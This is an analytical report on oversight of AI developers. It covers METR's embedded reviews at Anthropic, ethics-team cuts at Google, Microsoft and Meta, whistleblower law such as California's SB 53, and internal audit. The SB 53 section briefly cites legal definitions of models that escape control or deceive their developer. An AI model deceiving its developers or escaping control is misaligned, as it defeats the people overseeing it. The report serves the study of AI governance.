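- Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design, with a few exceptions.
- It encourages employees to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.
- It cannot veto publication, as it could for the October review, though it had not used that right.
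- It can demand redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR may tell readers how much access it really had.

An employee with a private concern is better off under these terms than under OpenAI's rules for Apollo Research, which require Apollo to tell OpenAI about unapproved contacts.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that it has no authority the company can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

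The complaint about METR's closeness to Anthropic is fair, but METR's record suggests that the relationship hasn't made it timid. It took no payment for its September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and its criticism became sharper over time. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture looks less independent because Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic says it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or the government, but neither source exists yet.

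Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that bank regulators place inside the largest banks, but METR has only a contract, not the legal authority those examiners have. Even legal authority may not be enough, since Lehman carried on trading after failing tests that its regulators had designed.

### A resignation in September

Internal critics can also resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026. Two colleagues who still worked there publicly agreed with him. The four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn all withheld their names, so this is some evidence that people at Anthropic feel safer disagreeing in public. How much courage it took depends on how far Coxon's views were from the company's, and Amodei himself called for the industry to slow down that same month. Two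 people are also a tiny share of the workforce, and their later careers at Anthropic will be better evidence than their statements.

### Reviews that come too late to stop a release

Timing limits the power of METR's reviews more than the reviews' terms do. The pilot appeared months after Opus 4 went on sale. METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 weeks after the model became public. The October and November 2026 reviews came 14 and 16 weeks after 15 July and covered the models that Anthropic had on that date.

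The more thorough reviews came too late to block a release, but METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before it was released. METR used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of access to the model. It called the assessment preliminary and looked only at the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

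Anthropic's position on the seven indicators is therefore uneven:

| Question | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the challengers? | Still Anthropic, for both internal and outside reviewers |
| Whom do they report to? | Unclear for the Stress-Testing team; a co-founder receives reports of breaches |
| What may they see? | Much stronger for METR |
| How long do they have? | Longer for reviews of reports; ten business days before Mythos 5.1 |
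| Can they delay a decision? | Weaker on paper since February 2026; METR has no veto |
| May they publish? | Stronger, though the company decides on redactions |
| What happens to objectors? | Two serving employees agreed publicly with a colleague who had resigned |

Anthropic gives METR better access and more freedom to publish than OpenAI does. OpenAI has a stronger formal check on releases, because a committee of its board can halt them. OpenAI also made a real sacrifice by pausing some training in August 2026. None of METR's reviews led to a comparable halt at Anthropic.

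METR's embedded team could change this, since it can watch a model during training. The August risk report's procedure for reviewing models before Anthropic's own staff use them could also change this, because the review comes early enough to matter. A published list of the models this procedure had delayed, with reasons, would be better evidence of internal challenge than another long review.

### More review, fewer promises

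Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August, when METR began reviewing the pilot report. By February 2026, revenue had reached $14 billion and investors valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop less than two weeks after announcing that valuation.

Apart from the order of events, the record fits poorly with the claim that success weakens internal challenge. Over the same period, Anthropic paid more attention to critics by publishing their disagreements, correcting a report because of their questions and giving six of them desks. If success had made its managers complacent, outside review should have been among the first things to shrink.

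Competition better explains the February change, and it is the reason Anthropic gave. Success may have contributed by giving Anthropic more revenue to lose if it kept its promise. In 2023 it had few customers and could offer to stop at little cost. By 2026, a long pause would have put billions of dollars of revenue at risk and given customers time to move to a rival. Managers can feel that pressure even when they take their critics seriously, and publishing more reviews does not reduce it.

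## Google, Microsoft and Meta: changes to ethics and risk-review teams

Google, Microsoft and Meta had been very profitable for years before they had safety teams to cut, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic became successful while still building theirs. Every change at the first three companies therefore came after success, so the order of events is weak evidence that success caused the changes. Other circumstances at the time of each change, such as layoffs or a race with a rival, are more useful to examine.

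Most of the teams that Google, Microsoft and Meta cut did ethics work on current products, such as checking whether a feature would expose private data or copy an artist's style. Tests for catastrophic risk came later, and other staff usually run them. A company can therefore cut one kind of work while expanding the other.

### Two departures from Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Google told her to withdraw it, and by early December she no longer worked there. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes her last message to colleagues and the response from Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research.

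| | Gebru's account | Dean's account |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She told the publicity and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and heard nothing useful for two months | The authors shared it one day before a deadline, when Google requires two weeks |
| Review | Managers ordered her to withdraw it and would not say who had objected | A team from several departments reviewed it and gave the authors its reasons |
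| Content | She answered the criticisms in a detailed document, which managers ignored | It left out research on more efficient models and on reducing bias |
| Departure | Google fired her | She said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, and Google accepted |

Both accounts of the notice could be true if Gebru announced the project early but submitted the finished paper late. Both sides also agree that she set conditions for staying. She said in Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation* that she had not resigned and had planned to respond after her holiday. Dean wrote that she had offered to work out a leaving date. Whether or not she had offered to resign, Google ended her employment at once instead of waiting, and told her that her message to colleagues was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

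One of Gebru's conditions was that Google name everyone it had consulted about the paper. Dean had some reason to refuse, since academic journals also keep reviewers anonymous so they can be frank. But Gebru said her manager would only read the criticism to her from a confidential document, which is a poor way to help an author correct mistakes. Her message to colleagues went beyond the paper and accused Google of paying lip service to diversity, according to Fortune (2020). More than 1,200 employees signed a letter calling her treatment "unprecedented research censorship", NDTV (2020) reported.

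Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, after locking her out of its systems for five weeks. It accused her of removing confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to Fortune (2021). Mitchell said Google was punishing her team for the distress Gebru's dismissal had caused, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two accounts, as with OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

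Shortly before dismissing Mitchell, Google put Marian Croak in charge of its responsible-AI research and promised to change its research and diversity policies, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021). Samy Bengio, who had managed both ousted researchers, resigned in April 2021. They had considered him an ally, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021).

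### In and out of DeepMind

Google has since moved its responsibility staff several times:

- In 2022 it put its Responsible Innovation team into the compliance unit of its global affairs division. Google said this would centralise governance, but some members feared they would end up protecting the company more than its users, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.
- In April 2024 it moved its responsible-AI researchers into Google DeepMind, its main AI lab, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google's *Building for our AI future* also promised clearer accountability and more investment in testing.
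- In August 2026 news emerged that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for global affairs in early September. The move would bring the team closer to Google's lobbyists, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

The 2026 move reversed the reasoning used in 2024, though the two teams may not have had the same members. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that staff feared losing independence, access and the ability to spot threats in new models. The fear about access is well founded, because people who no longer work beside a model's developers usually hear about problems later.

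The team's independence is harder to judge. After the loss of Columbia, investigators wanted NASA's safety authority to be separate from the shuttle programme. Google's global affairs department is similarly free of the pressure to finish a model on time. But part of its job is to defend Google to governments, so it has its own reasons to dislike an alarming report. The team's position would be much stronger if it could test unfinished models and send its results directly to whoever approves releases.

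DeepMind has several other bodies for internal challenge. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses AGI's risks and recommends safety measures, according to an April statement from Google DeepMind (2025). A Responsibility and Safety Council monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments, according to a December statement from Google DeepMind (2025). A Launch Review forum must approve releases, and an AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Google (2026).

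This is a lot of capacity, but most of the known members are executives, and it is unclear whether any of these bodies can overrule the company's leaders. A list of releases the forum had delayed would help answer that.

### Objections to the Pentagon deal

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its AI. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to prevent the deal from inside the company. He made his case to Dean over lunch, then to the company's top leadership, and offered a framework that nobody evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

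Turner's account is only one side, and Google could have considered his arguments and disagreed. But it suggests that employees could easily reach senior people and had no process that required an answer. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that multiple employees publicly said they had resigned over the agreement. In October the BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The following month, Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff at legally binding limits on what they can say. Such limits don't stop employees from objecting in meetings, but they take away the main option for those who are ignored, which is to speak publicly.

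### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team showed product designers how to apply the company's AI principles. It invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help them imagine the harm a product might do. The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven people, and Microsoft laid them off on 6 March 2023, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

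Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, explained the change. He said pressure from the chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider because of the team's concerns about harm to society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," he replied. He also said the work was moving into product teams. Most of the members got other jobs at Microsoft. Some of those who remained on the team said it could not carry out its plans at its smaller size.

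The team had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could imitate living artists almost perfectly. It suggested blocking artists' names and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in a few countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft chose other remedies, so the memo is evidence that the team could spot a problem, but not that managers ignored it.

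Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules, and said its overall investment in this work was growing. Its later figures support that. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. By the end of the year Microsoft counted more than 400, over half of them full-time. The full-time staff had grown by at least twice the peak size of the ethics and society team.

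Microsoft's AI red team, founded in 2018, looks for security flaws and harmful output, and had tested more than 100 generative AI products by late 2024. The ethics team that Microsoft closed had also asked broader questions that such testing can't answer, such as how a tool would affect artists' livelihoods. In February 2025 Microsoft published a safety framework covering weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. METR's pilot assessment of AI companies in early 2026 included Google and Meta but not Microsoft, so there is less outside evidence about how well Microsoft's current arrangements work.

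### Meta moves its reviewers, then automates reviews

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, a year after a vice-president had publicly praised it (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). A separate Responsible AI team lasted another year. Meta said it continued to invest in that team in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), written for a meeting at the start of November 2023, but had broken the team up by 20 November.

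Most members of Meta's Responsible AI team moved to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* reported that a spokesman, Jon Carvill, said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. They may well have done so, but they now worked for managers whose main task was to build products.

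For years, Meta had people check almost every new feature on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public debate. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and what they had to fix before launch. According to TipRanks, the plan covered sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

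Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and people would still handle new or complicated ones. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reported that products in the European Union would have a separate process. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* reported that an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission legally requires Meta to review privacy, and that Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme.

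Automation could even improve the reviews if it gives people more time for difficult cases. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes are dangerous, and hurried reviewers who look at all 1,000 catch 14 of the 20. If software approves 900 changes, including 4 dangerous ones, and people examine the other 100 slowly enough to catch 15 of the remaining 16, the new system catches one more dangerous change than the old one. But if the software approves 8 dangerous changes instead of 4, people can catch at most 12, which is fewer than the hurried reviewers caught.

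Meta can find out which is happening only if people recheck some of the changes that the software approved. In the example with 4 dangerous changes among 900, a random sample of 200 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of the 4. The questionnaire is another weak point because the software relies on the product team's description of its own work, much as NASA's senior reviewers relied on the booster engineers.

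In October 2025 Meta laid off staff in its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100 people, and said that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews. It cut about 600 jobs from its AI division the same week. Tests for catastrophic risk come under a separate safety framework that Meta published in February 2025, so the loss of product reviewers doesn't show that those tests got worse. However, by July 2026 Meta had weakened or dropped its promise to pause.

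### Success, layoffs or the race

| When | Change | The company's circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Gebru and Mitchell leave Google | Google dominates search and has no chatbot rival |
| September 2022 | Meta closes Responsible Innovation | Two months before Meta begins cutting 13% of its workforce |
| October 2022 | Microsoft shrinks its ethics team | Microsoft is hurrying to sell OpenAI's models |
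| March 2023 | Microsoft closes the team | Microsoft is cutting 10,000 jobs; Bing is gaining users |
| November 2023 | Meta splits up Responsible AI | Meta is trying to catch up in generative AI |
| April 2024 | Google moves researchers into DeepMind | Google is racing OpenAI |
| May to October 2025 | Meta automates reviews and cuts staff | Meta is rich but behind the leading labs |
| August to September 2026 | Google moves 90 people out of DeepMind | Google has a late model and is losing researchers |

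Microsoft's team was at its largest in 2020, and Meta was praising its own in 2021, when both companies were prospering. This fits better with the idea that prosperous organisations have the resources to keep critics than with the idea that success makes critics dispensable. ChatGPT cannot have caused the cuts of September and October 2022, because OpenAI released it at the end of November. But Microsoft was already rushing to use OpenAI's models, so competition over the technology began before the public noticed it.

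Company-wide layoffs only partly explain why Microsoft eliminated this team. IBTimes' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* (2023) reports that the company blamed its job cuts on the economic downturn and "changing customer priorities". Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* notes that Microsoft cut about 5% of its workforce, but it cut all seven people remaining on this team. Cutting seven salaries saved the company very little, and Montgomery had already cited speed as the reason for the team's larger cut in October.

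Microsoft does not fit threat rigidity very well either. It was trying to take customers from Google, and told investors that each percentage point of the search market was worth $2 billion a year. An opportunity like this can shorten the time for criticism, just as a threat can. Microsoft also moved ethics work to product teams, whereas under the theory threatened organisations centralise control.

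Google in 2026 is a better example of threat rigidity. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late, and several leading researchers had joined competitors. In August Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chairman, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reported to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in California. But Google had also just reported record cloud results, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, and it did not blame the late model for the change of leadership.

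Google was comfortable in 2020, and neither layoffs nor a chatbot race can explain what happened to Gebru, so her case fits success-induced rigidity better than any of the later ones. It is still weak evidence that Google had become less tolerant of criticism, because any company might resist a paper criticising technology it uses, regardless of its recent success. Dean wrote that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her colleagues. If many of those were equally critical of Google's own technology, the company had become less tolerant; otherwise, this paper may have been the first to test its tolerance.

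## Whistleblower law, internal audit and guaranteed access for evaluators

Google, Microsoft and Meta had set up their ethics teams by choice, so they could move or close them. Meta could automate its privacy reviews but not abandon them, because its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required them. Legislators and researchers have proposed other ways to preserve internal challenge when a company's leaders don't want it, and a few are already law.

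To compare whistleblower law, internal audit and guaranteed access for evaluators, suppose Ruth works for a large AI lab in California. The lab's plan gives her four weeks to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. After a rival announces a launch, her manager cuts the four weeks to one. Ruth writes to him that a week is not enough, and he replies that the release date stands.

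### What California protects

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their employees can make two kinds of protected report:

- **A danger.** Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. It must involve a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escape control.
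- **A breach of the law.** Any employee may report one. If the company has annual revenue above $500 million, breaches include failing to follow its own published safety framework.

An employee may report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a boss or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

Ruth's job probably puts her in the group that may report dangers, although LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that courts may have to decide who belongs to it. But she can't describe a specific danger, because she had no time to run the tests that might reveal one. If her one week of testing turned up something alarming, she would have a much better case.

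An evaluator whose testing time is cut to one week may do better by reporting a breach of the lab's framework. If the framework promises four weeks of testing, the cut breaks that promise and could cost the lab up to $1 million. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, the lab can say that one week was appropriate. The lab would also break the law if it published a materially misleading account of her tests.

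Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the person who used it monthly updates, and share reports and responses with directors at least once a quarter. Anonymity may not protect Ruth, since few people know that she lost three weeks. The channel is also slow. If directors receive these reports every 13 weeks and her complaint arrives at a random point between them, the chance that they will see it before her week is up is only about 8%.

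SB 53 would help Ruth more if the lab fired her for making a protected report. She would have to show that the report probably contributed to her firing. The lab would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. That demanding standard could matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals. A judge could also order temporary relief during the case, and would have to consider whether her treatment might frighten her colleagues.

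The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten or eleven minutes. A lawsuit for damages is a much stronger deterrent. LawAI also points out that the law doesn't cover contractors or outside evaluators, even though labs often hire contractors to test their models. If Ruth were a contractor, she would probably have none of these protections.

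### Europe and Congress

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act, starting in August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. According to LawAI, it also protects family members, which matters when both partners in a couple work in AI. People may report to their company or to a public authority, and may go public if neither acts in time or the danger is imminent. If the employer then punishes them, it must prove that it had another reason. Each country sets its own penalties.

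Ruth, in California, would probably struggle to use the directive. A colleague in a Paris office could use it, but only to report a breach of the Act, and a manager's decision to shorten one test may not be a breach.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee and had moved no further by June 2026, according to *S. 1792*, a page on the bill tracker LegisLetter. Under the bill, workers could take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. Anyone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay.

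That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill in early December 2026, according to The Washington Sun, so the protections were not yet law.

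The federal proposal would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that American law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that the amendment would also protect contractors. Ruth would no longer need to argue about how many people an attack might injure. But she would still need to identify a specific danger, and a missing test is hard to present as one.

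Two other proposals overlap with it. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, has its own whistleblower protections but would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That could suspend parts of SB 53. In October, three House members introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at any workplace under the FTC's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

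### What the labs have promised in writing

Since SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, the wording of those frameworks determines much of what employees can report. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in their study from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on practices that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop, so low scores were to be expected. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

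Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%. The table gives some of the governance scores for five companies.

| | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk committee | Protection for speaking up | All governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 90% | 49% |
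| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% | 25% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% or less | 75% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 12% |

Risk culture includes everyday habits such as safety drills. NVIDIA scored highest on it, with 75%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

These scores measure written commitments, and companies' conduct may be better or worse. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation. Anthropic's 75% for outside audit is for a yearly check that it followed its procedures, which would not show whether they worked. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the researchers scored. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for outside audit, but the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI,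 had helped write its framework.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some of their promises without a clear explanation. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The company still described one of those councils in public months later, so the edit doesn't show that the councils lost their role.

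A law that fines companies for breaking promises, but doesn't specify how strict the promises must be, gives them a reason to promise less. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days. That is too slow to help Ruth, because her lab could replace "four weeks" with "sufficient time" on the day it shortened her test and justify the change after the launch.

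### Auditors who answer to the board

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report to its board. Banks and listed companies have long had them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how an AI lab could do the same, with auditors examining three things:

- the model, including whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what it can really do
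- the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response
- governance, including who may approve a release, what the board hears and whether the lab follows its own framework

Auditors check whether a safety team's tests and safeguards are sound and whether managers follow the rules for that work, so auditors should not review controls they recently helped to design. In Ruth's case, an auditor would ask who shortened her test, whether that person had the authority, and whether anyone told the board.

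An internal audit would come too late for this release. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and Ruth's model would go on sale after one week. Companies typically audit their high-risk areas once a year, and Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases. But an auditor could still discover a pattern that Ruth might never see in her own job, such as the lab cutting testing short before three of its last four releases, and report it to the directors.

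The auditors might be employees or an outside firm. Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may suspect them of favoring their employer. An outside firm looks more independent, unless it also hopes to sell consulting to the lab. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mix of the two, with a chief auditor on staff who brings in specialists when needed and keeps the most sensitive material inside the company.

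Their proposal is so far only a design, and they found little evidence that anyone yet audits AI labs this broadly. Experience in other industries is sometimes discouraging. Lehman Brothers was slow to act on its internal auditors' advice about stress tests. Before hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had risk registers and written procedures but had not fixed security holes it knew about. Auditors who read only the documents could have missed this. They also need to interview staff and see incident records, which are among the things companies are least willing to share.

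The EU already requires something similar, though less specific. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must make somebody responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing its most serious risks properly, but they don't have to set up an audit department.

### Investigations and access by right

Some rules would make outside scrutiny compulsory. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents whether or not the airline wants an inquiry, and can demand records and testimony. AI has no equivalent. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. According to LawAI, the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

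Many serious incidents would also fall outside SB 53's definition, which covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic damage, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it fell into the deception category.

Congress is considering broader proposals. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026, would set national standards for independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Great American AI Act would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

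A mandatory investigation would begin only after Ruth's model had done harm. It could still affect her manager's decision beforehand, because he would know that investigators might read her memo and his reply. This incentive is weakest for rare disasters, which he may reasonably expect never to happen while he is in charge.

Standing access for outside evaluators could help sooner. With a legal right to work inside the lab, they could read Ruth's memo that week, ask her manager about it and tell the public that the lab had done a quarter of the planned testing. METR's staff inside Anthropic have something close to this access, but by contract. OpenAI has not yet delivered the "employee-like" access that Altman promised.

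Labs reasonably object that evaluators could reveal trade secrets, and that every additional person with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gives spies another target. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, monitored sessions and access that expires. Under SB 53, companies may remove secrets from the documents they must publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the originals for five years. A similar rule could apply to evaluators' reports.

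These objections are much weaker when an evaluator is checking whether a lab listens to its critics. To find out what happened to Ruth, the evaluator needs the test schedule, two messages and perhaps an hour with her manager. Publishing that information might embarrass the lab but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or copy the model.

A legal right of access would also prevent a lab from shutting evaluators out for writing a harsh report. Evaluators would still have a reason to be lenient if the lab chose and paid them. A regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all the labs, although it would need enough expertise to choose well.

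Only a guaranteed minimum testing period would give Ruth her three weeks back. At one major release every 110 days, four weeks is about a quarter of the time between models, which is a serious disadvantage for a company racing its competitors. A rule that applied to every lab in the country would stop domestic rivals from gaining by testing less, but not foreign ones. The lab could also meet the requirement by giving Ruth four weeks with an early version and then changing the model. Even if she tested the final version and found a serious problem, her manager could still release it unless somebody outside his chain of command had the power to refuse. Investigators recommended a similar independent authority for NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.
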